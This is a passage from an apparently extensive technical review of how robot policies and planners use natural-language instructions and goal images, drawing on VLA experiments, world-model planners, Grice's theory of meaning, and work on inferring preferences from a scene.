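- $\pi(a \mid v, \ell)$ is the probability of the action given both the image and the instruction.
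- $p(a \mid v)$ is its probability given the image alone.
- The fraction compares how likely the instruction is once the action is known with how likely it was from the image alone.

Suppose every cabinet in the training data comes with the instruction "open the cabinet". The image then predicts the instruction almost perfectly, so knowing the action barely helps predict it, and the fraction is close to 1. The formula reduces to $p(a \mid v)$, and the network can fit the training data without using the words. A listener likewise learns nothing from "tidy up" if the owner says it no matter what she wants.

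This experiment is better evidence about the tasks than about VLAs in use, because a network that can succeed without instructions might still follow them when given them. Testing that requires changing the instructions given to a VLA that has learned from both images and instructions.

### Removing and replacing the words

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave five trained VLAs an empty instruction.

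| VLA | LIBERO-Object, correct instruction | LIBERO-Object, empty | LIBERO-Goal, correct instruction | LIBERO-Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | not reported | not reported |

The results show that VLAs differ in how much they depend on language. On the same tasks, one model did almost as well without the instruction, while another could do nothing without it. The training data matters as well as the design. A version of SmolVLA trained on a different benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82% of easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one.

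A VLA that needs the instruction may still not use its meaning. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, slightly more often than when they asked for it. The sample is small, but with a robot that behaves this way, an owner who tries to cancel a default by saying "don't move the car" could cause the robot to move it.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept each scene fixed but asked for a different object from the one the robot had learned to pick up there. All the objects were visible and within reach. On LIBERO-Object, four robot policies went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real arms, π0.5 went for the old object in 80.8% of trials and a newer GR00T model, N1.7, in 94.2%. Two of the four policies were world-action models, which learn to predict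 future images as well as actions, so learning to predict a scene does not by itself make a robot follow instructions about it.

The same study has the best evidence that the words affect what the policies do. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, all four policies did worse at their original tasks in every LIBERO group. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. The salad dressing example is therefore not typical of how these policies respond to corrupted instructions.

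However, a network could be sensitive to words without understanding them. If it had learned each instruction as a label for a familiar routine, an unfamiliar sentence would disrupt it just as badly. The results of smaller changes to the instruction fit this explanation. When Jiang and colleagues replaced only the nouns with random ones, π0.5 still did the original task in 96.6% of trials on LIBERO-Object and 81.5% on LIBERO-Goal, although the instruction no longer described that task.

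Studies of the networks' internal calculations also give mixed results. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured how much different changes to an instruction affected the movements that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 computed. More general wording had relatively little effect, which is mostly desirable. Naming an object that was not in the scene also had little effect, which is undesirable. Deleting the instruction or reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had a large effect. Wulff and Cangelosi stress that they measured whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets it correctly.

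Information about the requested object does enter the network. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the policies' internal activity that could identify the object named in the new instruction, even though the robots mostly reached for the old one. The instruction contributed much less than the images to calculating the movement, and when the network processed the new object's name, its attention could stay on the old object in the picture.

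Grant and colleagues found a possible reason in the part of π0.5 that generates movements. They recorded its activity during one task and copied it into the network during another. In 99.6% of cases, the robot followed the path of the recorded task, even though the scene was different. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm after making a recording on a real arm, the copied activity sent the arm to the old position in all 50 trials. Without it, the arm tracked the object normally. The copied activity therefore seems to encode a route to particular coordinates, not a description of the task that could include a qualification such as "but keep the receipts".

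### Telling a VLA how to do something

Most of these tests concern which object the robot handles or which task it performs. Park and colleagues then ran a more controlled test than the one with the live planner, using instructions about how to perform the task. They collected episodes in which a VLA had failed, and a large AI model wrote a correction of one or two sentences for each. They checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 matched what had gone wrong.

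They then repeated each failed episode in three ways. The first was a plain retry with a new random seed, which slightly changes the robot's movements. The second added the correction to the instruction, and the third added a reversed correction that gave the opposite directions or timing. The three general VLAs recovered from 28.2% of their failures on a plain retry, 12.8% with the correction and 11.8% with the reversed correction.

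The retry had an advantage because both kinds of correction kept the random seed that had led to the failure. It is fairer to compare the correction with its reverse, and the difference between them was not statistically significant for any of the five VLAs. One of the five was the model from Lian and colleagues, which they had trained specifically to make its actions depend on the instruction. That training helps it identify the task, but Park and colleagues found no clear sign that it used advice about how to do it.

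Park and colleagues suspected the training data. Standard datasets pair a whole episode with one sentence, so the words stay the same while the arm approaches, grasps and carries the object. The researchers added a sentence describing the arm's movement to each segment of 43,771 recorded episodes. After training on these, the robots moved in the direction specified by a correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for the original models and 50% by chance. VLAs can therefore learn to respond to some language about how to move, although this did not consistently make them more successful at their tasks.

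The improvement did not extend far beyond the kind of language in the new sentences, which mostly described directions of movement. In one test, a barrier that the cameras could not see blocked one side of a carrot, and the robot was told which side to approach from. In every successful attempt, it passed over the barrier. In two other tests, the robot was told which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. In successful attempts, it followed these instructions about as often as chance would predict, with or without the extra training.

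These instructions stated the limits outright, so the results are more worrying for limits that an owner leaves unsaid. A language model could correctly infer that the arm should not carry a full cup over the owner's receipts and pass that warning to a VLA, which might still move the cup over them. It would be safer to enforce such a limit in a planner that controls the path directly, or in a program that checks each movement.

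### Comparing imagined futures with a sentence

World models can keep language involved until the robot chooses a movement. In Li and colleagues' Grounded World Model, the planner predicts what a short video of each candidate movement would show and picks the movement whose predicted video best matches the instruction. It relies on an existing model, normally used to search for videos by text, that turns videos and sentences into lists of numbers. Videos and sentences that match get similar lists.

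The cost of a candidate movement is:

$$C(a) = -\,B\big(P(E(o, R(a)))\big)\cdot B(\ell, E(o))$$

- $a$ is the candidate, and $R(a)$ is a set of drawn frames that show only the robot making that movement.
- $o$ is the current camera image, and $\ell$ is the instruction.
- $E$ is the video encoder from the search model.
- $P$ is the predictor, the only part that Li and colleagues trained. It outputs the encoding it expects a real video of the movement to have, including what happens to the objects.
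- $B$ is the last stage of the search model, which condenses its input into one list of numbers, scaled to length 1.
- The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For lists of length 1, this gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

The minus sign gives a better match a lower penalty. The predictor needed no text in its training data because the search model already connects videos with words.

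Li and colleagues tested the system on 288 simulated tasks that required general knowledge about food, animals, landmarks and similar topics. Each instruction asked the robot to pick up one of four cubes and place it on one of three pictures. The planner chose among 12 recorded movements and succeeded in 87% of tasks, while ten VLAs trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22%. Choosing at random would succeed in about 8%. When the researchers gave the planner the true future videos instead of predicted ones, it reached 93%, so comparing videos with text worked well and prediction errors lowered its success rate only slightly.

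With a later version trained on real robot data, the planner completed all 70 trials in a simulated scene. V-JEPA 2-AC, the distance planner that works from a goal image, chose from the same candidate movements and completed 25. This is close to the direct comparison between words and pictures that the studies of household norms lacked, but the two systems use different world models. Each instruction also had one correct object or destination, which the goal image showed too. The language system was better at recognising the stated goal, but the trials did not test whether it could infer an unstated one.

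The other tests also concern reference and wording. The instructions given to a real robot arm included "pick up the tool used to clean shoes" and "place it in the container made of paper". Understanding them requires knowledge about brushes and boxes, but a robot that followed them literally would do exactly what the speaker wanted.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing an unstated norm when they asked the robot to push one of three cubes and checked whether the others moved. None did in 300 trials, although the robot pushed the right cube at least 3 cm in only 153 of them. The instruction did not say to leave the other cubes alone, so this is some evidence for a default of not disturbing the rest of the scene. The evidence is weak because the candidate actions were all single straight pushes with a narrow fingertip, and the planner never had to choose between a quick path that knocked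 something over and a slower one that did not.

Matching video to text could preserve some defaults. Videos labelled "tidying a desk" probably show ordinary tidying, so the search model may place that sentence closer to a video of someone filing receipts than to one of someone shredding them. Such a preference would resemble Levinson's rule that a plain description refers to the normal case. Nobody has checked whether the Grounded World Model has this preference.

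The formula also does not represent the speaker's reasons. Like the literal listener in the RSA model, it compares her message with each outcome but not with other messages she could have chosen. In the version trained on real data, its predictions cover about three seconds, so harm that appears later does not affect the score. The planner also ranks the candidate movements without requiring a minimum score, so if all of them are bad responses to "tidy up", it carries out the least bad one, whereas a language model might have asked for clarification.

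"Tidy up" poses a further problem because it covers many movements. In the test with 288 tasks, a simple program split each instruction into a "pick up" part and a "place" part, and the planner scored the movements against one part at a time. When the planner used the whole sentence instead, success fell from 87% to 73%. The program could find the two parts because every instruction followed the same template. "Tidy up" has no such parts, so something else has to translate it into moving these receipts to that drawer. If a language model does this, most of the pragmatic inference happens before the world model receives a sentence.

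### Turning the sentence into targets

Another way to give a distance planner an instruction is to predict the state that would satisfy the instruction. LAGO, the system in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, does this without producing a picture. It predicts encodings, the same kind of numbers that a planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC computes from a goal image.

LAGO uses one network to make two kinds of prediction. When the network receives an action, it predicts the next state. When it receives an instruction and a number between 0 and 1, it predicts the state that fraction of the way through the task. LAGO enters 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 to get five targets, the last of which is the finished state. It learned to do this from 10,000 expert demonstrations labelled with instructions, and it predicts new targets each time it plans.

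The planner then searches for actions whose predicted results pass close to the targets:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda^k \left( -\tau \log \sum_{h=1}^{H} \exp\left(-\frac{d(\tilde z_h, z_k)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

- $K$ is the number of targets, and $z_k$ is the encoding of target $k$.
- $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and $\tilde z_h$ is the encoding it predicts for step $h$.
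- $d$ is the average squared difference between two encodings.
- $\tau$ sets how strictly the formula picks out the closest step. At the low value LAGO uses, the large bracket is roughly the distance between the target and the nearest point on the predicted path.
- $\lambda$ is a number up to 1 that can give later targets less weight.

A path therefore scores well if it comes near each target at some point, even if it does not go straight from one to the next.

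Most of LAGO's instructions leave little to infer. Two of its four test environments use coordinates, as in "move the cube to position [x, y]". A third, called Kingdom, leaves more to infer. In it, a knight on a grid with walls, characters and water follows instructions such as "reach the left of the dragon". Stepping into the water ends the attempt in failure, so the knight has to avoid it even though the instruction does not mention it.

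At a medium distance, LAGO succeeded in 84% of attempts, while the best planner that used a goal image succeeded in 15%. A goal image shows where the knight should end up but not which route he should take. LAGO's intermediate targets supply a route, which LAGO learned from experts who had walked around the water.

This shows that a system can respect a limit that the instruction leaves out, but not that LAGO inferred the limit from the instruction. Success in every task required staying out of the water, whoever gave the instruction and however they phrased it, and the demonstrations already avoided the water. The water is closer to a physical hazard than to a social norm, because no one's permission would make it safe to enter.

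The intermediate targets mark a safe route, but they also divide a long trip into short ones. With only the final target, LAGO never succeeded in Kingdom at this distance, and it also failed in a simpler environment with two rooms and no water, because one distant target gives the planner too little guidance. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain in Kingdom came from avoiding water and how much from the shorter trips.

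Other systems generate the goal as a picture. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* describes two examples. In 2023, Kevin Black and others used an image-editing model to produce pictures of intermediate goals. Yilun Du and others generated whole videos from an instruction. A robot can then work out which actions would lead from one picture to the next. The owner of the desk would no longer have to tidy it herself to get a goal image, but generating images or videos takes a lot of computation.

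### What fits into a target

Suppose such a system turns "tidy up" into a picture of the owner's desk. If its training examples show how people usually tidy, the picture may include the Lego car in one piece and the receipts in a tray. A distance planner could then act on the picture without any information about owners or receipts. The conversion can therefore preserve sensible inferences about how things should look at the end.

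The planner cannot recover conclusions that don't show in the picture, such as that the robot should not read the owner's letters or carry a full cup over the receipts. The picture also cannot convey a rule such as "ask before you move anything personal", because the rule describes something to do before there is a result to show.

A series of target images can convey more than a single one. If the images show the robot carrying the cup around the receipts, they can steer the planner toward that route. However, LAGO's scoring rewards a path for passing near the targets and does not penalize what happens between them. A video would leave fewer gaps, but neither a video nor a series of images can show that the robot has permission to touch something.

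The conversion can also add requirements the owner never had, such as an exact position for the car. LAGO has a related problem because it learns to predict targets by minimising squared error. If the demonstrations for one instruction end in different states, the prediction with the smallest error is their average. For example, if half of the experts put the receipts in a tray on the left and half in a tray on the right, the average of the two encodings may not correspond to any possible arrangement of the desk.

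The planner receives a target but no indication of how confident the system was in it. A language model that considered two readings of "tidy up" could ask the owner which she meant, but once the system has settled on one picture, the planner has no second reading to ask about.

The owner can look at a generated picture before the robot starts, which is one practical advantage over LAGO's lists of numbers. If the car is missing or in pieces, she will probably notice and stop the robot, though she can't see where any missing receipts will go.

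## Whether a goal image can be read as a message

A helper who receives a photograph of the bare desk might guess where the missing receipts should go using only what he knows about receipts. He might also learn something from the owner's choice of this photograph, but only if he can treat it as a message. Grice considered whether a photograph can be a message before he worked out his theory of implicature.

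### Grice's photograph and his drawing

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two senses of the word "mean". Spots mean measles whether or not anyone intends to communicate this, which Grice called natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full because the conductor uses them to say so, which he called nonnatural meaning.

He then compared two ways to let Mr X know that his wife and Mr Y are too familiar with each other. An informer could show Mr X a photograph of the pair or a drawing of them. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. The drawing works only if Mr X thinks the informer wants to tell him something, since otherwise it might be a doodle. Grice concluded that the drawing has nonnatural meaning and the photograph does not. In his account, a person means something by an act if he intends it to affect an audience,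 and intends this to happen partly because the audience recognises that intention.

A goal image is supposed to produce an action, and Grice also gave examples of getting someone to act. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving. Someone who wants a greedy visitor to leave the room can throw a pound note out of the window or point to the door. Waving and pointing depend on the other person recognising what is wanted, while blocking the road and throwing the money do not.

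A distance planner reduces the distance to whatever encoding it receives, so it would also act on a photograph of a neighbour's desk sent by mistake. The goal image affects it as the policeman standing in the road affects a driver, whether or not any intention is recognised. A photograph can show how a desk looked without anyone intending anything by it, but it becomes a request only if someone intends it as one. A human helper who found a photograph of a tidy desk on the floor would have no reason to move anything. If the owner handed it to him, he would tidy because he recognised that she wanted her desk to look like that.

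### Three ways to make the picture

How much more the helper can infer depends on how the owner made the image.

| Image | What the owner chose | What the absence of the receipts shows |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot from last month, taken to sell the lamp | To send this photograph | No receipts lay there that day |
| Staged photograph | The arrangement, the camera position and the frame | She moved them and did not show where |
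| Edited image, with the receipts erased from a photograph of the messy desk | Every difference from the present desk | She wants them off the desk |

The snapshot is closest to Grice's photograph. Sending it is a deliberate act, so the helper can take it as a request. But details such as the angle of the lamp show how things were last month, and reveal little about what she wants now.

The edited image is closest to the drawing. The desk never looked the way the image shows it, so a person who found the image by accident would learn nothing reliable about the desk's past. Because the owner erased only the receipts, the helper can tell which change she cares about. But she could erase them without deciding where they should go, whereas to stage a photograph she would have had to put them somewhere.

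The staged photograph records a real desk, as the snapshot does, but the owner arranged the desk and chose what to include. All three images could look identical, so a robot would need to know how she made the one it received before it could draw conclusions from her choices.

### The case for pictorial implicature

Catharine Abell, in *Pictorial Implicature*, argues that viewers interpret pictures using Grice's Cooperative Principle. The figure on the door of a women's toilet often has a triangular dress and a head that floats above its shoulders. Viewers know that no such women exist and assume that the maker would have given some sign if she had wanted to depict one. They therefore take the figure to stand for an ordinary woman.

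Viewers also fill in what a picture leaves out. Someone who sees a picture showing a man from the front assumes that no electric cables stick out between his shoulder blades. Abell argues that if the maker had wanted to depict a man with cables, the picture would have needed to show them in order to be informative enough.

The same reasoning lets the helper assume that the receipts go in the usual place, because the owner should have shown where if she wanted them somewhere unusual. But she did not show the usual place either, so the symmetry problem arises again. The helper can resolve it only because he already knows what people usually do with receipts.

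Photographs complicate Abell's account because they can show things nobody meant to show. In 1914, Heinrich Hoffmann photographed a crowd in Munich that turned out to include Hitler. Abell attributes this part of the picture's content to the intentions behind the camera's design, since people build cameras to depict whatever is in front of them. That may explain why the photograph depicts Hitler, but it doesn't mean Hoffmann wanted to convey that Hitler was there. Likewise, a goal image can show the lamp's shadow even if the owner has no wishes about the shadow.

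Abell also limits viewers to general knowledge when they work out an implicature. They may not use knowledge of how someone came to make the particular picture, because makers usually don't know who will see their work. In this respect, a goal image is more like a remark in a conversation. The owner makes it for one desk and one helper, who can compare the picture with the desk in front of him.

Scholars also disagree about whether pictures have explicit meaning at all. In relevance theory, a listener who hears "It's off" has to work out that "it" is the milk and "off" means sour. The completed statement is called an explicature because it develops a meaning encoded in the words. Most pictures have no vocabulary or grammar, so by this definition everything they communicate is an implicature, including that there is a car on the desk.

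Forceville and Clark (2014), in *Can Pictures Have Explicatures?*, consider whether to widen the definition of explicature. Their main example is a cartoon that seems to show explicitly that a man is operating a camera and to imply that images can mislead. Viewers also identify the people in a picture much as listeners work out what "it" refers to. But a wider definition would blur a clear boundary, and Forceville and Clark leave the question open. Under either definition, the helper has to infer where the receipts go, because the photograph doesn't show it.

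Their photograph of two deckchairs and a parasol by the sea is a more useful example here. In a holiday brochure, it suggests a pleasant place to stay. In a department store's brochure, it advertises the chairs, and in a leaflet for beach workers, it shows how to set them out. Only the leaflet makes it a goal image. A worker reading it would not think he was responsible for the blue sky, because he knows what his job is and therefore which parts of the picture to reproduce.

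### How people adapt drawings to the viewer

Fan, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication*, tested whether people draw with a viewer's needs in mind. They put 192 people in pairs and showed both partners the same four objects. One partner drew a target object and the other tried to pick it out. The four objects sometimes belonged to one category, such as dogs, and sometimes to four different ones. Another 112 people later tried to match each drawing to its object among all 32 in the experiment, without knowing which four the original pair had seen.

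| | Four objects from one category | Four objects from different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Average drawing time | 30.3 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Partner picked the right object | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| New viewers picked the right object from 32 | 54.2% | 37.5% |

People spent less than half as long on a drawing when a rough one was enough. Their partners understood these quick drawings almost perfectly, but new viewers found them harder to identify. Judged only by resemblance, the quick drawings would have seemed worse, although they served their purpose better.

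Fan and colleagues explained this with a version of the Rational Speech Acts model in which the speaker chooses a drawing instead of a sentence. The value of a drawing is:

$$U(s) = w_i\big[\,w_d \ln V(t \mid s) + (1-w_d)\,\mathrm{sim}(s,t)\,\big] - w_c\,C(s)$$

- $s$ is the drawing and $t$ is the target.
- $\mathrm{sim}(s,t)$ measures how strongly the drawing resembles the target.
- $V(t \mid s)$ is the probability that a simulated viewer, who compares the drawing with all four objects, picks the target.
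- $C(s)$ is the cost, which rises with the time the drawing takes.
- $w_i$, $w_d$ and $w_c$ set how much each part counts.

The researchers compared the full model with one that ignored the other three objects and one that ignored effort. They used the log Bayes factor, which is above zero when the full model explains the data better. It was 16.1 for the comparison with the model that ignored the other objects and 9.5 for the comparison with the model that ignored effort. When the researchers measured resemblance with a neural network instead of human judgments, the advantage from including effort fell to 2.0 and disappeared in two of five splits of the data. The evidence that people consider what else the viewer might pick is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are saving effort.

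These results concern the person who draws. The simulated viewer only compares the drawing with the objects, much like the literal listener, and real partners could have done well by doing the same. The experiment does not test whether they also reasoned about what the drawer had left out.

Photographs also give the sender fewer decisions to make. Drawing the lamp would take time, so someone who leaves it out of a drawing has probably decided that it doesn't matter. A camera records the lamp without extra effort, so its presence in a photograph may not reflect a decision. The owner can still choose what to put on the desk and what to include in the frame.

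She and a regular helper might also develop customs about such choices. *Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions* (2021) describes a later drawing game in which pairs came to rely more on their shared history and less on resemblance alone. After enough photographs, a folder at the edge of the frame could come to mean "file whatever was here".

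### The missing receipts in numbers

Suppose that the owner wants either to have the receipts filed in a folder or to have them binned. From what he knows about owners, the helper gives filing a probability of 0.90 and binning 0.10. If both wishes would lead her to send the same photograph, it does not change these probabilities:

$$\frac{0.90 \times 1}{0.90 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 1} = 0.90$$

A distance planner has no such prior, and it scores both outcomes equally. If the bin is beside the desk and the folder is in a closed drawer, the planner will probably put the receipts in the bin because that is easier.

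Now suppose that the owner stages the photograph. Half of the owners who want the receipts filed would include the folder in the frame, and nobody who wants them binned would. A photograph without the folder therefore has a probability of 0.5 if she wants filing and 1 if she wants binning:

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.5}{0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 1} = 0.82$$

Owners who want the receipts thrown away might also show them in the bin. The next table varies both habits and shows what the helper would conclude when the photograph shows neither the folder nor the bin. The percentages are made up to show how the inference works.

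| Owners wanting filing who would show the folder | Owners wanting binning who would show the bin | Probability of filing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.98 |

The other ways she could have framed the photograph play the same role as the other things a speaker could have said. They provide evidence of what she wants only if her wishes affect the framing. She did not frame the old snapshot to show what should happen to the receipts, so the first row applies.

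Reasoning about the sender can also make the helper less likely to save the receipts. The wording "tidy up" was evidence for keeping them, because an owner who wanted everything discarded could have said so. The photograph is evidence for filing them only if people who want receipts binned are more likely to show the bin than people who want them filed are to show the folder. None of the studies described here measured these habits for goal images, so a robot that guessed them could do worse than one that relied on its prior.

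If the owner includes the folder, the helper can be certain in this example that she wants the receipts filed. The distance planner would put the folder in the right place but might still bin the receipts, because a closed folder can look the same with or without them inside.

### Demonstrations chosen to teach

A learner can also infer a goal from a demonstration, and a good teacher chooses one that rules out the wrong goals. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani give an example in which a green block and a red block are close together and a blue one is further away. A teacher wants to show that blue should be close to green. If she moves the blue block to the green one, it also ends up near the red one, so the learner can't tell which pair matters. If she moves the green block to the blue one,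 the red block stays behind and the goal is clear.

The researchers trained simulated robot arms as teachers and learners, with 35 possible arrangements of the blocks as goals. The learner estimates the teacher's goal with this formula:

$$P(g \mid d) \propto P(g)\prod_i \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

- $g$ is a possible goal and $d$ is the demonstration.
- $P(g)$ is the prior probability of the goal, which is the same for every goal unless the researchers specify otherwise.
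- $\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$ is the probability that the learner itself would take action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ if it were pursuing that goal.

The product is high when the learner would have acted as the teacher did.

An ordinary teacher learned only to achieve the goals. A "pedagogical" teacher also earned a reward when it could work out its own goal from its movements, which encouraged movements that made the goal clear. In 500 situations where one arrangement could satisfy two goals, ordinary teachers gave ambiguous demonstrations 64% of the time and pedagogical teachers 9%.

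Some learners, which Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call "pragmatic", received a similar reward for recognising their own goals. The table gives the results after 100 demonstrations per goal.

| Teacher and learner | Inferred the goal correctly | Could achieve the goals | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, ordinary learner | 30.9% | 50.2% | 0.15 |
| Pedagogical teacher, ordinary learner | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.31 |
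| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 61.3% | 84.8% | 0.52 |
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 69.2% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

Training the learner helped more than training the teacher, and training both worked best. The gap between the worst and best combinations shrank with 1,000 demonstrations per goal, when the worst scored 0.70 and the best 0.82.

Calling these learners "pragmatic" overstates what they do, because they judge a demonstration by what they would have done themselves and don't consider why the teacher chose it. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent has a model of the other, and cite earlier work on robots that do consider a teacher's intention to teach.

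The block example carries over to images because the two demonstrations end in different arrangements. A photograph of all three blocks together fits several goals, while one with the red block apart makes it clear which pair matters. An owner teaching this way would show the folder in her photograph. A robot that assumed she was teaching would therefore treat the folder's absence as strong evidence against filing, as in the table row where filing falls to 0.47. If she had simply taken a quick picture, that assumption would make the robot far too willing to bin the receipts.

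The method also had help that a household robot might lack. Teacher and learner shared the same list of goals, and the teacher told the learner whether each guess was right. No combination learned to achieve all the goals with fewer than 100 demonstrations per goal, and a robot's owner is unlikely to provide that many.

### What the current state shows

The state of the desk is evidence of what its owner wants, even if she has sent no message. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In the paper's example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

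Their algorithm turns this into a calculation:

1. The researchers list features that Alice might care about, such as the number of broken vases, and give the algorithm the rules by which the environment changes.
2. For any set of weights on these features, the algorithm works out how Alice would probably have acted.
3. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the current state $s_0$ most likely, adding up every past that could have led there:

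$$\theta_{\text{Alice}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

4. It adds these weights to those of the task she stated, and the robot plans for the total:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{task}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the stated task counts.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small simulated worlds. One robot followed only the stated task. Another also received a penalty for any change to the listed features. A third received a penalty for making states harder to reach. Breaking a vase, for example, makes it impossible to return to a room with an intact vase.

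| Test | Stated task only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for losing reachable states | Inference from the current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Avoid a moving toy train as well | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Pick apples, with no stated task | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Keep the train powered, though the task doesn't mention it | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
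| Avoid a vase that Alice never passed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

In the train test, the robot with a penalty for any change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. The algorithm that inferred Alice's preferences left the train alone. That algorithm also picked apples because it saw some already in the basket, and put a battery in the train because Alice had evidently used one before.

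The algorithm failed on the last test because Alice's route never took her near the vase. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was no evidence of her wishes. When the researchers did not tell the algorithm where she had started, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and then it avoided the vase.

The receipts on the desk may have been lying next to the bin for weeks. Binning them takes a second and filing them takes longer, so the fact that the owner has done neither is better evidence that she wants them filed than that she wants them binned. Suppose owners who want filing are three times as likely to leave such a pile as owners who want binning. The probability that she wants the receipts filed, which was 0.82 for the photograph without the folder, then rises to 0.93.

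In Grice's terms, the pile is more like the measles spots than the conductor's bell, since the owner did not leave it there to tell anyone anything. A robot that receives an instruction can therefore draw the same inference from it. The old snapshot could be the same kind of evidence, because it records a desk that she had arranged to suit herself. If the car was in one piece at the back, she probably liked it there, even if she took the picture to sell the lamp.

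The method is far from ready for use on a real desk. Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic, particularly that the algorithm has a model of how the environment works and that people have written down the relevant features. The algorithm also needs an assumption about how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too long, it still tends to learn what to avoid but becomes worse at learning tasks. For example, if Alice picked only two apples over a long assumed time, the algorithm would infer that she didn't want apples much.

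Tidying a messy desk is also difficult because it requires change, while the inferred preferences usually favour leaving things as they are. Shah and colleagues simply added the two sets of weights. They suggest a better system might separate what Alice was trying to do from what she wanted to leave undisturbed, or ask her when they conflict.

### Recent work with vision-language models

A vision-language model already has some knowledge of desks, folders and receipts, so it could remove the need to list features by hand. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on GPT-6 Astra that received text and a picture of the desired layout. The agent succeeded in all three trials of arranging blocks in a T shape and all three of arranging fruit. The fruit task took 49 decisions and about 12 minutes on average. In preliminary comparisons, the results looked closer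 to the desired layout with the picture than without it.

The picture helped by specifying positions and spacing that would be tedious to describe. The agent succeeded if it reproduced the layout shown, so these six trials don't test whether it could infer something the sender had left out of the picture.

*Casper* (2025) describes a system that infers what a person wants without words, from how he steers a robot by remote control. One vision-language model lists tasks that make sense in the scene, and a second uses recent camera images and the robot's movements to pick the most likely one. The system offers help only when it is confident. For example, if the user begins to turn the robot in a room with several pieces of furniture, the system waits until he steers towards one of them. A robot with a goal image could similarly list "file the receipts" and "bin the receipts" as candidates and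 wait for better evidence before acting.

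## What the vagueness of language costs, and when it outweighs the gain

An instruction usually leaves more outcomes open than a goal image does, so the robot sometimes picks one the speaker didn't want. How harmful these mistakes are, and how to remedy them, depends on why the instruction left the outcome open.

"Put the orange in the bowl" is ambiguous when there are two oranges on the table, but the speaker has one in mind and could say which. "Put the orange near the bowl" is vague, and if the robot asked her for an exact limit, she would have to make one up. "Tidy the fruit" is general, because it covers every orderly arrangement. She may have left the choice open because any of them would suit her.

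| Kind | Does the speaker have one outcome in mind? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: "the orange", with two present | Yes | Find out which |
| Vagueness: "near the bowl" | Roughly | Choose a clear case, such as 5 cm away |
| Deliberate generality: "tidy the fruit" | No | Choose whatever is convenient |

"Tidy up" can be ambiguous if the room has two desks, vague about how neat the desk should be, and general about where the lamp goes, all at once. But the owner didn't mention her receipts because she took it for granted that nobody would throw them away, not because she meant to leave that choice to the robot. The words alone don't distinguish what she took for granted from what she left open, and a robot that confuses the two can do damage.

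### Is vagueness a defect?

The economist Barton Lipman has been asking since 1999 why languages contain vague words. The full abstract of the latest version of his paper, *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025), is "I don't know."

His puzzle comes from game theory. *Explaining vague language* (2024) summarises the result that vagueness, in the sense of a speaker using a mixed strategy, can't be strictly better than precision at equilibrium. A speaker with a mixed strategy sometimes applies a word to a given case and sometimes doesn't. At equilibrium, neither she nor the listener could do better by changing strategy alone.

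Suppose a cup stands 20 cm from a bowl, and the owner calls that distance "near" half the time. Her average success is midway between what she would achieve by always calling it "near" and by never doing so, so it can't exceed the better of the two. She would therefore do at least as well with a fixed boundary. In *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited*, Franke describes the same problem for the evolution of language. Standard models predict that communication becomes ever more efficient, which makes it odd that vague words have survived.

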